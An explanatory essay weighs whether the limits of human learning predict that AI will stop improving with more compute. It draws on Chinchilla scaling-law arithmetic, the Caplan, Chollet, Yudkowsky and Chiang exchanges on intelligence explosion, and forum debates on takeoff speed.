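# Do the limits of human training show whether AI will keep improving with more compute?

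## What is being compared, and what "compounding" means

People who train for something usually improve quickly at first and slowly later. A chess beginner gets better every week, while a club player with twenty years' experience hardly changes. An average pupil who stays in school longer learns more but doesn't become a genius. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems also improve with training, and for years the companies that build them have given each new system more compute, meaning the amount of calculation used to train or run it. Some observers infer that AI will level off with more compute, as people do with more training.

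The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar inference on the economics site Econlib (2013), commenting on a debate about whether a machine could repeatedly make itself smarter until no human could follow it. He observed that clever adults do not get cleverer over time, and that even those who devote their lives to studying intelligence do not seem to raise their own. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked. He added that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually flatten out.

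The chess player at the club, though, shows how much a learner improves with more practice, while Caplan's scholar of intelligence shows whether a learner can use what it has gained to become better at learning. Much of the argument over AI treats these as the same question, so we need a few terms to separate them.

### Models, training and compute

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, software compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this across trillions of tokens of training data. The model's average prediction error is called its loss.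 Pre-training requires roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute it takes grows with both the size of the model and the length of the text.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Sutskever described the simplest method. The model receives a problem and takes perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps towards an answer. A grader scores the answer, and that score is the training signal for every step, so the model learns nothing from a long task until it has finished.

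Compute also matters after training, when a model uses it to work on a problem. This compute is called thinking time, and Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes OpenAI's finding that more of it predictably goes with better answers. So "more compute" can mean a bigger model, more training text, more graded practice or more thinking time on one question.

### The Chinchilla formula

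A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as its size, training data or compute grows. The best known dates from 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for its limited training data. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow.

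Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data from the published plots and found that these constants fitted it poorly. They estimated E at 1.8172, A at 482.01, B at 2085.43, α at 0.3478 and β at 0.3658.

Chinchilla, the model the formula is named after, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size penalty is about 0.082 and its data penalty about 0.075, so scaling could remove at most 0.157 of its loss. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times the text, would need a hundred times the compute and would cut that 0.157 to 0.069. Another hundredfold increase in compute would cut it to 0.030. Each increase helps less than the last, and none takes the loss below 1.817. If the model stays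 at 70 billion parameters and only the training text grows, the loss can't fall below about 1.899, because the size penalty remains.

How developers divide compute between model size and training data also matters. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text, and beat Gopher across a large range of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and practitioners adopted a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the same ratio works for small and large amounts of compute because the two exponents are nearly equal.

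The formula is now dated. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio of 20 minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, and developers now train small models far past it because they are cheap to run. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts large runs poorly from small ones, with errors that grow as the gap in compute widens. The formula also covers only pre-training. Sutskever, going by what he had read on Twitter, told Patel that companies were by then using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training.

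E is a floor under the error in predicting text. The formula doesn't cover what a system very close to that floor could do, so E does not establish a limit on ability. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) is scathing about the returns to scale, but it allows that real-world effects may grow much faster than the technical measures.

### Diminishing returns, ceilings and compounding

Someone who says that AI will level off as people do may be making any of three distinct claims. The first is that returns diminish, meaning that each further unit of input adds less than the one before. The second is that there is a ceiling, a level that no amount of the same input can pass. The third is that gains do not compound. Gains compound when they make the next gains larger or quicker, as interest does when a saver reinvests it.

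| Gain at each step | Total after 4 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … (half the last) | 18.75 | 19.98 | just under 20 | 20 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … (10 divided by the step number) | 20.8 | 29.3 | 45.0 | none |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 … | 40 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 10, 11, 12.1, 13.3 … (a tenth more than the last) | 46.4 | 159 | 11,639 | none |

Returns diminish in the top two rows, but only the halving gains have a ceiling. An observer who has seen the learner gain 10 and then 5 cannot tell which of these rows the learner is in. Similarly, a human plateau, a stretch in which measured skill stops rising, may mark a ceiling or gains too small to notice. Steady gains of 10 neither diminish nor stop, but they do not compound. Gains compound only in the bottom row, where each gain enlarges the next.

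The table assumes that input grows in equal steps, but compute has grown exponentially. Korinek reports that the compute used to train leading systems had doubled about every six months, or quadrupled every year, partly because chips got cheaper and partly because annual spending nearly tripled. Suppose that ability is the base-10 logarithm of compute, a rule with severely diminishing returns. Quadrupling compute then adds log 4, or about 0.6, to ability. A developer who starts with 1 unit of compute adds 3 more in the first year, 12 in the second and 48 in the third, and ability rises by 0.6 each time. The gain per added unit of compute therefore falls by three quarters each year, while ability rises at a steady rate. Forethought likewise describes AI progress as impressive relative to time but unimpressive relative to resources.

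If human skill followed the same logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in practice would add the same amount of skill. A pianist who practises 1,000 hours a year reaches 10,000 hours after a decade, but reaching 100,000 would take another 90 years. A developer whose compute quadruples yearly gets a tenfold increase in about twenty months. The pianist would therefore seem stuck even though the same rule applies to both, because the pianist adds the same number of hours each year while compute has multiplied. Human skill may not follow a logarithm, but the example shows that a flat curve over a lifetime is weak evidence of a ceiling. If spending on compute stopped multiplying, AI progress under this rule would also slow down, as the pianist's does.

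Complaints that scaling has "hit diminishing returns" are therefore often confused. The short note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* observes that returns have diminished all along, as the known scaling laws predict, and that the phrase really refers to results worse than those laws predict. Only such a shortfall would be news.

Whether returns diminish also depends on how ability is measured. The forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that the logarithm is the natural scale because an AI system's chance of success at a given task then traces a symmetrical S-shaped curve. Its author guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) adds about 50 IQ points, with a range of 25 to 100. One commenter replied that test designers choose questions that AI systems will not master too quickly, so the curves would look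 much the same however fast AI was improving. This is a strong objection, because ability has no agreed unit and a change of unit can turn shrinking gains into equal ones. But if no amount of compute could lift a system past the level of a good graduate student, that ceiling would exist on any scale.

### Raising c once, or feeding o back in

Compounding can be described with a function o(i, c), the ability of the AI system that a builder of ability i produces with resources c. The builder may be a team of engineers, a team with AI assistants, or an AI system working alone.

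Raising c once gives the same builder more resources. If a team gets ten times as much, its product improves from o(i, c) to o(i, 10c), and the process ends there unless somebody finds still more resources. Feeding o back in makes the finished system the next builder. The first system has ability o(i, c), the second has ability o(o(i, c), c), and so on, even if c never changes. This is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a better one, which helps to build a better one still. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly enough to include cases in which humans still do almost all of the work.

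Feedback does not guarantee compounding. Hold c fixed, start with a builder of ability 100, and try three simple forms for o:

- If o = 60 + 0.5i, successive systems have abilities of 110, 115 and 117.5, and the series never reaches 120.
- If o = i + 10, they have abilities of 110, 120 and 130.
- If o = 1.1i, they have abilities of 110, 121 and 133.1.

These lines produce the halving, constant and growing gains in the table. In each case the next gain equals the last one multiplied by the number in front of i, which is 0.5, 1 or 1.1. Compounding depends on how much a slight improvement in the builder improves the system it builds. The Chinchilla formula cannot supply that number, however well it fits, because Hoffmann and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data but not the builders. We need evidence to tell whether real AI research behaves like any of these lines.

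Gains can also compound by coming sooner. Suppose every system is 10 points better than its builder, but the first takes twelve months to build, the next six, the next three, and so on. If build times kept halving, the whole endless series would fit inside two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* centers its analysis on this generation time, the time one system takes to build the next, and predicts that something would stop any real process before it ran to infinity. Growth that compounds early can still level off in an S-curve. Caplan's remark about self-reinforcing processes is compatible with that but, as a reader commented on his Econlib post, leaves open how high the plateau is.

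### What in a person corresponds to compute?

The human side of the comparison is just as loose. Compute has at least these candidates for a human counterpart:

- **Hours of practice** at one skill, which resemble reinforcement learning on one kind of task.
- **Years of schooling**, or childhood as a whole, which resemble pre-training on general text.
- **Brain size**, which resembles the number of parameters.
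- **Time spent thinking** about a problem, which resembles a model's thinking time.

Patel suggested to Sutskever two human counterparts to pre-training, the first fifteen or so years of life and the three billion years of evolution that produced the human learner. Sutskever saw some similarity to both but doubted that pre-training has a human analogue. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a pre-trained model and knows much less, but somehow knows it more deeply.

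Other writers describe the gains in terms of a workforce. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* speculates that a tenfold increase in effective compute could provide three times as many copies of an AI worker, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. On that guess, one AI as good as the thousandth-best software engineer would be replaced by three faster ones, each as good as the fiftieth-best.

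The forecast depends on which comparison we choose. If compute is like practice, the many people who stopped improving as they practiced give us reason for caution. If compute is like brain size, human history offers almost no evidence, because nobody has ever had a brain with ten times the usual number of neurons. A commenter signing as Carl made that point under Caplan's post, adding that digital minds could also think faster and copy themselves. If compute is like a larger workforce, the right comparison is with firms and research fields, and a student's school record is barely relevant.

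These choices have led to three views. The first is that people level off because of something general about learning and self-improvement, so AI will level off with more compute too. The second is that people level off because nobody can enlarge, speed up or copy a human brain, whereas more compute lets developers do all three with an AI. The third is that today's AI is like a student with little natural aptitude who has practised a great deal, so more of the same training will improve its performance on familiar tasks without giving it the aptitude it lacks.

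## The view that human limits foretell AI limits

Caplan wrote his Econlib post in response to a debate between Robin Hanson, another economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above the human level, would arrive. Caplan agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all.

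### Caplan: nobody does this now

Caplan began with the rule that observation teaches us more about the world than imagination does. We can imagine a mind that keeps making itself smarter, but we don't observe people who do this. Scholars of intelligence are his best test case, since they know the research and have good reason to apply it to themselves.

In his second argument, that self-reinforcing processes flatten out, he granted that some creature might do it. In terms of o(i, c), he expected a better builder to produce a better system, but with each improvement smaller than the last.

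Caplan concluded that when a prediction contradicts everything he observes, his fallback is "I'll believe it when I see it." A reader named Luke asked whether he would have said that about the first atom bomb. The physicists who built the bomb were right to expect an explosion that nobody had ever seen, because they understood the chain reaction. Caplan's rule makes sense only where nobody has a theory that good, but in 2013 nobody had one for self-improving machines.

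His evidence from IQ is weaker than it looks because an IQ score compares a person with others of the same age, so it can stay flat while the person's abilities grow. A commenter signing as Ken P pointed out that an infant may have a high IQ and still solve far fewer problems than an adult.

Other readers disagreed with Caplan for incompatible reasons, as one of them, Stephen Diamond, noticed. Some said that people do make themselves more intelligent by learning how to study and rehearse music efficiently, and by extending their minds with pencil, paper and computers. Others said that of course people can't, because they have no good way to modify their own brains. Human experience is evidence about self-improvement in general if people can improve themselves and the gains still dwindle, but it provides little evidence about a machine that has the means to improve itself if people never had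 them.

### Chollet: ability depends on surroundings

François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, offered an explanation for what Caplan had observed. Yudkowsky quoted Chollet's 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet argued that intelligence depends on more than the brain. It develops in a particular body, upbringing and culture, and it suits particular problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence, and they cannot acquire language when they return. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Chollet thought that improving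 such a person's brain would have achieved little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not raise its output if the other machines stay the same.

Chollet also argued that if the brain were what limits problem-solving, people with IQs far outside the normal range would live extraordinary lives and solve problems that others thought unsolvable. Most of them don't, so he inferred that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably do no better than a smart contemporary human.

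Like Caplan, he argued that feedback loops are common but rarely cause explosive growth. Good manufacturing robots help to make better ones, a large empire can conquer more land, and a rich investor has more money to invest. In each case, other parts of the system become bottlenecks, and growth is linear or S-shaped. His closest parallel to a self-improving AI was science. He estimated that physicists made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

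This argument is stronger than Caplan's because it gives a cause for the limit. If a mind's surroundings set that limit, it applies to AI as well as to humans.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky did not try to prove that an intelligence explosion would happen. He asked whether Chollet's arguments showed that it couldn't.

One of those arguments relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Chollet concluded that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky answered with a coin. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

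(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always answers 73%. A person is more general still, and can notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails. None of these methods would help in a world where every sequence was equally likely, because even a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over such worlds, but ours has patterns. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to our world, though how general a mind can become remains an open question.

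On upbringing, Yudkowsky compared the feral children to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, which also fails to develop properly without input. He argued that evolution had no reason to build a brain that could develop without light or company, because children nearly always had both, so the feral children don't show that such a brain is impossible. He agreed that any mind needs some experience to master a problem, but said Chollet's argument requires a large amount. A machine that learned to control an octopus's body in three days would still need experience, but too little to slow progress.

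Yudkowsky answered that exceptional people differ little from everyone else. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and it could not have contained much new machinery. Suppose that some mental ability needs ten genetic parts, and that half the population carries each one. Only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts. Complex machinery must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and the range from dull to brilliant people reflects small variations on one design. Yudkowsky also noted that the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, yet nobody infers from this that humans can't reach the Moon.

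Yudkowsky also pointed to a case where human performance was a poor guide to what AI could do. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and within three days it was far stronger than any human player. No person could have reinvented the strategy of Go alone and then beaten the masters. So the best human performance does not, in general, mark the limit of what a mind can do. He argued that anyone who thinks it does for general intelligence has to explain why that case is special.

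Go may be a special case because it has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can produce as many practice games as it needs, whereas a chemist has to wait for the experiment. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of distinction and saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to reason well, but he didn't show that no such line exists, and he allowed that someone might yet argue for one. AlphaGo Zero refutes the general rule that human limits apply to all minds, but not Chollet's claim about surroundings, because the program had ideal surroundings.

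On feedback, Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor at each step. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has done roughly that, which makes the claim false as stated. Chollet had also denied that researchers' brains were ever a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine the same researchers thinking a thousand times faster. He guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because they would still have to wait for their computers, but said it would certainly speed up.

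He conceded more about science, broadly agreeing that its recent progress had been linear, but he blamed bureaucracy, which would not hamper a machine working alone. This is the weakest part of his reply, because science is the human activity most like the process in dispute and he offered no evidence that bureaucracy was the cause.

Chollet has since put his case differently, in an undated post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. The post describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder, and says that at some point the ball is so round that further work hardly matters. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height but thinks the rest is mostly wrong. If the ratio measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill, a best possible value may well exist, but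 Chollet would still have to show that people are close to it. Even a mind that had reached it could keep gaining skill from more experience, which is one of the things compute provides.

### Chiang: how would anyone do it?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves, as Olsen describes it in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang's essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", appeared in *The New Yorker* on 31 March 2021, according to *Until Its Time Comes*, a response that accepts most of his arguments but not his conclusion.

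Chiang argued that believers in an intelligence explosion must suppose that a person with an IQ of 300 could, among other things, work out how to raise someone else's IQ from 300 to 350. He saw no reason to think that intelligence works like this. Whether it does is a good question, and one usually left out of accounts of an intelligence explosion. Someone may be brilliant at solving problems and still have no idea how to make a brilliant person more brilliant. In Chiang's view, self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation as a whole.

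Some believers answer that a designer could raise a system's intelligence without fully understanding it. Chiang thought they were imagining hidden "intelligence knobs" that a clever enough designer would find. He also considered running the machine faster. If a program as capable as an average human programmer ran a hundred times faster for a year, it would be like locking an average programmer in a room for a hundred years with one assignment. The program would do a great deal of work, but only what an average programmer could do in a century.

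The blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* objects to the size of Chiang's steps. Going from 300 to 350 sounds impossible, but going from 300 to 301 sounds manageable, and fifty such steps cover the same distance. This objection works only if the steps stay the same size. Caplan predicted that they would shrink, so the blogger has assumed what is in dispute.

The same post has a better answer about the knobs, which is that AI developers already have one in compute. They can use it to build a more capable system without understanding the resulting network. The blogger also accepts that a mind's generality may have a limit, but sees no reason for it to lie near the human level. It might be several orders of magnitude higher.

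### The 2019 exchange: why has no person taken off?

Two years before Chiang's essay, contributors to the forum LessWrong had argued over the same comparison in the discussion *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?* (2019). They were debating whether takeoff, the passage of AI from below human ability to far above it, would be fast. Gloor observed that people who read self-improvement books rarely change their lives. He suggested that most of them had already picked up the useful advice by watching others, or lacked the judgement to use it. Someone who had grown up without books or company might gain much more. He speculated that the first AI able to choose well what to learn from the internet might be in that position.

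Another contributor, Donald Hobson, argued that self-improving AI would take off. His model was essentially the function o(i, c), with resources fixed at a generous level that included 20 years to think. A dog could not build anything smarter than itself, but a team of human experts could, if we assume that people will one day build superhuman AI. So a builder at some level of ability between the dog's and the experts' would produce its exact equal. A less able builder would produce something worse than itself, and a more able one would produce something better.

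Hobson guessed that the result is very sensitive to the builder's ability, so that a small advantage grows more than tenfold at each step. He reasoned that people with IQs of 90 and 120 differ little on an absolute scale, yet the second would make a far better attempt at building AI. If the break-even level is 100 and advantages grow exactly tenfold, a system that passes it by 0.1 builds one of ability 101, which builds one of 110, which builds one of 200. Hobson thought a handful of such cycles might take less than a day if research talent rather than compute limited progress.

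The first person to reply argued that people can already improve themselves, so by Hobson's reasoning the smartest person, or the one best at self-improvement, should have taken off and become enormously powerful, which hasn't happened. They added that compute was clearly a limiting factor at the time, and asked why that would change.

Hobson answered that people can't improve themselves in the relevant sense, because they can't read or rewrite their own source code. Self-help books give the brain more data but don't change its hardware or operating system. He conceded that his argument would fail if everyone knew the right algorithm and progress came from building supercomputers. He placed AI research in 2019 somewhere between that world and one in which talent decides everything.

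Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked whether Hobson meant that extra resources do nothing for people. Hobson said he meant only that a good education can't make a person seriously superhuman, any more than it can bring a chimpanzee to human level. He said serious genetic modification might, but that this would amount to building an AI out of protein. Shah replied that the fact that nobody had done this yet seemed quite relevant.

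He then asked whether Hobson meant that people's returns to resources fall over time, so that their ability approaches a limit, and added, "If so, why won't that apply to AI?"

Shah also found a gap in Hobson's argument. Hobson assumed that compute would not be the bottleneck in AI research, yet expected an AI that matched human researchers to quickly surpass them once it had more compute. If the bottleneck was something else, more compute should not remove it. Shah thought the argument could work only if the bottleneck was algorithms and somebody made a sudden leap in them, which he saw no reason to expect.

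Hobson's point about source code does not fully answer Shah's question, because Hobson identifies something that people lack but not how much a machine would gain from having it. A program that can read its own code may find nothing worth changing, just as a scholar of intelligence can read every paper on the brain without becoming any smarter. But Shah only asked a question. He doubted that there would be a sudden takeoff and did not say that AI would level off, so that conclusion needs an argument he did not give.

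### The argument from failed long thinking

A newer version of the argument concerns thinking time. It arose after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The forum post *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* ("cot" is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out) proposed that giving today's model a hundred times the thinking time would show what a model trained with a hundred times the compute will be able to do. A reader objected that no amount of thinking would let GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, solve problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

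Another reader argued that if one person solves a difficult problem in a month and a less capable person has failed after 20 years, the second person seems unlikely to succeed in 40 years. If reasoning models resemble people in this respect, there will be problems they never solve, however long developers let them run.

Machines would at least find this out quickly. The same reader estimated that a large model produces about 100 tokens a second around the clock, while a person thinks at perhaps one token a second for eight hours a day. At those rates, the model produces 300 times as many tokens a day and would get through 20 years of human thought in about 24 days. The reader concluded that a model that can solve a hard problem at all will probably solve it sooner than a person would.

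The reply was that comparing 20 years with 40 is a straw man, because returns to thinking time are logarithmic. A participant in the same thread wrote the rule for models like o1 as the logarithm of training compute plus the logarithm of thinking time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one month to 20 years is about 2.4 tenfold steps, while going from 20 years to 40 adds only 0.3 of a step, so we should expect little improvement from it even if no ceiling exists. A fair test would multiply the time by a hundred, comparing a person who has failed for 100 months with the same person after 10,000 months. Nobody has run this test, because 10,000 months is 833 years.

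The first reader was not persuaded. They explained that the claim was that the curve levels off even on the logarithmic scale, before it reaches such lengths. If many short efforts eventually solve a problem, they argued, it must have broken down into easier ones and was never so hard. They also noted that a person who worked for 10,000 months would benefit from everybody else's discoveries in the meantime, so the experiment would no longer measure what one mind can do by thinking longer.

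One commenter replying to this understated the human evidence by saying that a career spent on one problem is at most a thousand times as long as two hours of good thinking. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, which is 40,000 times as long as two hours, so people supply evidence across more than four tenfold steps. For a problem that takes an able person a month, though, a career covers fewer than three, and hardly anyone of modest ability devotes a career to a problem that they keep failing to solve. The same commenter pointed out that persistent people tend to be more intelligent. Most of the failures that would settle the matter therefore went unrecorded, because people gave up first.

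Even a long record of progress might not show whether it is growing logarithmically or approaching a ceiling. The post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers a thinker who tries the most promising lines of inquiry first. If their promise ranges over many orders of magnitude, total progress approaches a ceiling but looks much like a logarithm over a wide range of effort. The post adds that assuming such a wide range of promise largely assumes the conclusion. Someone who sees steady logarithmic gains over three tenfold increases in effort therefore can't tell whether a fourth will bring the same gain or almost none. This uncertainty weakens both the argument from failed long thinking and the reply to it, because the reply needs the logarithmic gains to continue.

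### The premise the view needs

Caplan, Chollet and Chiang all start from facts about people, and most of their critics accept those facts in some form. Clever adults do not keep getting cleverer, exceptional minds seldom achieve results in proportion to their intelligence, and extra years rarely help someone master work that is too hard for them. To forecast AI's limits from these facts, one must also assume that whatever stops people also stops machines.

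That premise is easier to defend for some causes of human limits than for others. A machine faces the same obstacles as people if they stop improving because the remaining discoveries are harder to find or because experiments take time, but not if they stop because a skull holds only so many neurons. For the view to hold, the obstacle would also have to stop machines at about the same level of ability as people.

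## The view that people are limited by a fixed brain and AI is not

A student who stays in school for another year learns more with the same brain. A school can't add neurons to that brain or copy the student so that each copy can take a different class. A developer with more compute can build a larger network, train it on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and run thousands of copies of it. If people level off because their brains are fixed, their plateaus are weak evidence about whether AI will level off, since its network can be made larger.

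Biology has no quick way to train a larger brain. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, estimates how long it might take to raise a person with a brain twice the usual size. In AI, training compute rises with roughly the square of the number of parameters, because a network twice as large should also be trained on about twice as much data. By the same rule, if an ordinary brain takes 15 years to train, one twice as large would take 60. Networks also tend to improve slowly for most of their training and quickly near the end, so Gros expects the large-brained person to lag behind everyone else for the first 40 or 50 years. Evolution would hardly favour that, though he notes that energy use may be what actually limited brain size. A developer training a network twice as large can shorten the wait by using four times as many chips.

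People who hold this view therefore compare extra compute to innate differences in ability rather than to extra schooling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that the best researchers in some fields produce hundreds of times as much as their peers, although their brains are not much larger and their schooling was not much longer. The paper mainly measures output by citations, which probably exaggerate the gap because well-known papers attract more of them. Its other example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. Since thousands of weaker players together did not match Kasparov, an enlarged mind might be worth more than a great many copies of an ordinary one.

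Einstein is the favourite example. In 1905, while working full time at the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that some small biological difference between his brain and an ordinary physics professor's was enough for this, and that his brain did not need three times the training compute.

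One commenter replied that Einstein made so many discoveries because he was somewhat ahead of everyone else, so his discoveries are almost no evidence of how much more intelligent he was in absolute terms. This is a good objection, because large differences in achievement, though real, may come from small differences in ability. A sprinter who is 1% faster than the rest, for example, wins every race.

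### Carl's reply to Caplan

Carl, who raised the possibility of a tenfold brain in a comment on Caplan's Econlib post, argued more generally that scholars of intelligence don't get smarter because they have no technology for re-engineering themselves, whereas programmers can already rewrite software. People do use the few means they have of raising their children's intelligence. Some choose partners or egg and sperm donors partly for intelligence, and parents protect their children from lead poisoning and iodine deficiency.

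He then asked what would happen if someone set every trait that varies among people to its best value. Intelligence varies with genes as well as with the number of neurons, and nobody has all the gene variants that raise it. Someone who did would be much smarter than anyone ever observed. On this argument, combining advantages that people already have separately would be enough to produce a superhuman mind, without any new principle of thought.

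The genetics of intelligence is roughly as Carl assumed. According to *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence*, genes account for about half of the variation in intelligence, through thousands of variants with small effects. Suppose there were 1,000 variants, each carried by half the population and each adding the same amount. An average person would have 500 of them, and the highest count among eight billion people would be about 600, or about six standard deviations above the average. Someone with all 1,000 would be more than thirty standard deviations above it.

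This arithmetic assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range anyone has measured. A variant that helps an average brain might do nothing for a brain that already has 900 others. But Carl's conclusion would hold even if only a small part of the predicted gain were real, and it would be surprising if the best possible combination of variants were no better than that of the best person born so far.

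He granted Caplan's point that self-reinforcing processes flatten out, but said that technology often flattens out far beyond its closest biological competitor, as with nuclear weapons and fibre-optic cables. Another reader, Eelco Hoogendoorn, answered that the brain already works at the level of single molecules and is far more energy-efficient than silicon, so machines would soon run into physical limits. The brain's efficiency affects how much energy machines would need to match it, but it doesn't establish a limit near the human level. A brain runs on about 20 watts, according to the forum post *AI self-improvement is possible*, and a large data centre can draw millions of times as much.

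Carl also thought copying would raise average ability. The average person is far less able than the best, but a developer can copy its best AI system so that every AI worker is about as good as that one.

### Gloor on advice and early differences

People can't rebuild their brains, but they can read books about how to use them. In the 2019 LessWrong discussion, Gloor suggested that many readers lack the judgement to use such books. He added that some people can't tell good information from bad, and others draw bad conclusions from good information.

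Gloor illustrated how much that judgement might matter with an example of two fifth-grade pupils, in which a small difference in disposition becomes an enormous difference in ability. One pupil is slightly more curious and productive and a little more concerned with what is true. At first this pupil scores 100% on tests and the other 95%. The stronger pupil then reads more books, chooses more useful ones and connects what they contain, while the other begins to skim whatever is hard. By the end of university, the stronger pupil can match or beat the other even in the other's own specialism.

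A constant advantage would not produce a gap that large. If the stronger pupil gained 5% on the other every year, the gap after twelve years would be a factor of 1.8 (1.05^12). A tenfold gap would require a gain of about 21% every year. The story therefore works only if the advantage grows, with better judgement leading to better reading, which further improves judgement. Gloor describes such a process but offers no measurements of real pupils.

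He also imagined copying his own mind at 12 into a computer and giving the copies the whole internet and 1,000 years to study it. He doubted that they would produce anything useful. He thought copies of his mind at 19 probably wouldn't either, but had some chance of doing extremely well. He suspected that there is a threshold between those ages, above which a group of minds can organise its own learning. If so, a person stuck just below it would gain little from centuries of study, while an AI might cross it with a modest improvement.

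However, Gloor's pupils differ in what they pay attention to, and so in the data they learn from, not in the size of their brains. A developer could give an AI better data or better judgement about data, but that is different from giving it a larger network.

### Millidge's puzzle

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, saw a conflict between scaling laws and the differences in ability among people. In *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), he pointed out that human brains vary in size by less than a factor of two. He thought the data people learn from also varied little by the standards of scaling laws. Under those laws, such small differences should hardly affect performance, yet some people make technological advances while others struggle with simple intellectual tasks.

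The Chinchilla formula shows how little the size of a brain should matter if brains followed it. With the original estimate of 0.34 for α, giving a network 30% more parameters multiplies its size penalty, A/N^α, by

1.3^(−0.34) ≈ 0.915

which is a cut of a little over 8%. For Chinchilla, with its size penalty of 0.082, the total loss would fall by 0.007, or about a third of one percent. Doubling the parameters would cut the size penalty by 21%, and multiplying them by ten would cut it by 54%. Halving it takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, which is far outside the human range.

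Brain volume is only a rough stand-in for the number of parameters. Millidge noted that mutations might affect how densely neurons are packed, so two brains of equal volume could contain quite different numbers of neurons. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also found that the formula fits the Chinchilla data, on which it was built, relatively poorly compared with more flexible statistical methods. But no modest correction to the formula would make an 8% cut in one part of the error large enough to explain the difference between an average physicist and Einstein.

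### The under-trained brain

The amount of data a person receives makes the puzzle harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if the best balance between size and data were the same for brains as for AI systems, a human brain should learn from roughly 10,000 times more data than anyone sees in a lifetime. The usual rule for AI systems is 20 tokens per parameter, so the brain would be getting the equivalent of 0.002 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a figure of about 1,900 for LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from Meta, which is nearly a million times the brain's figure.

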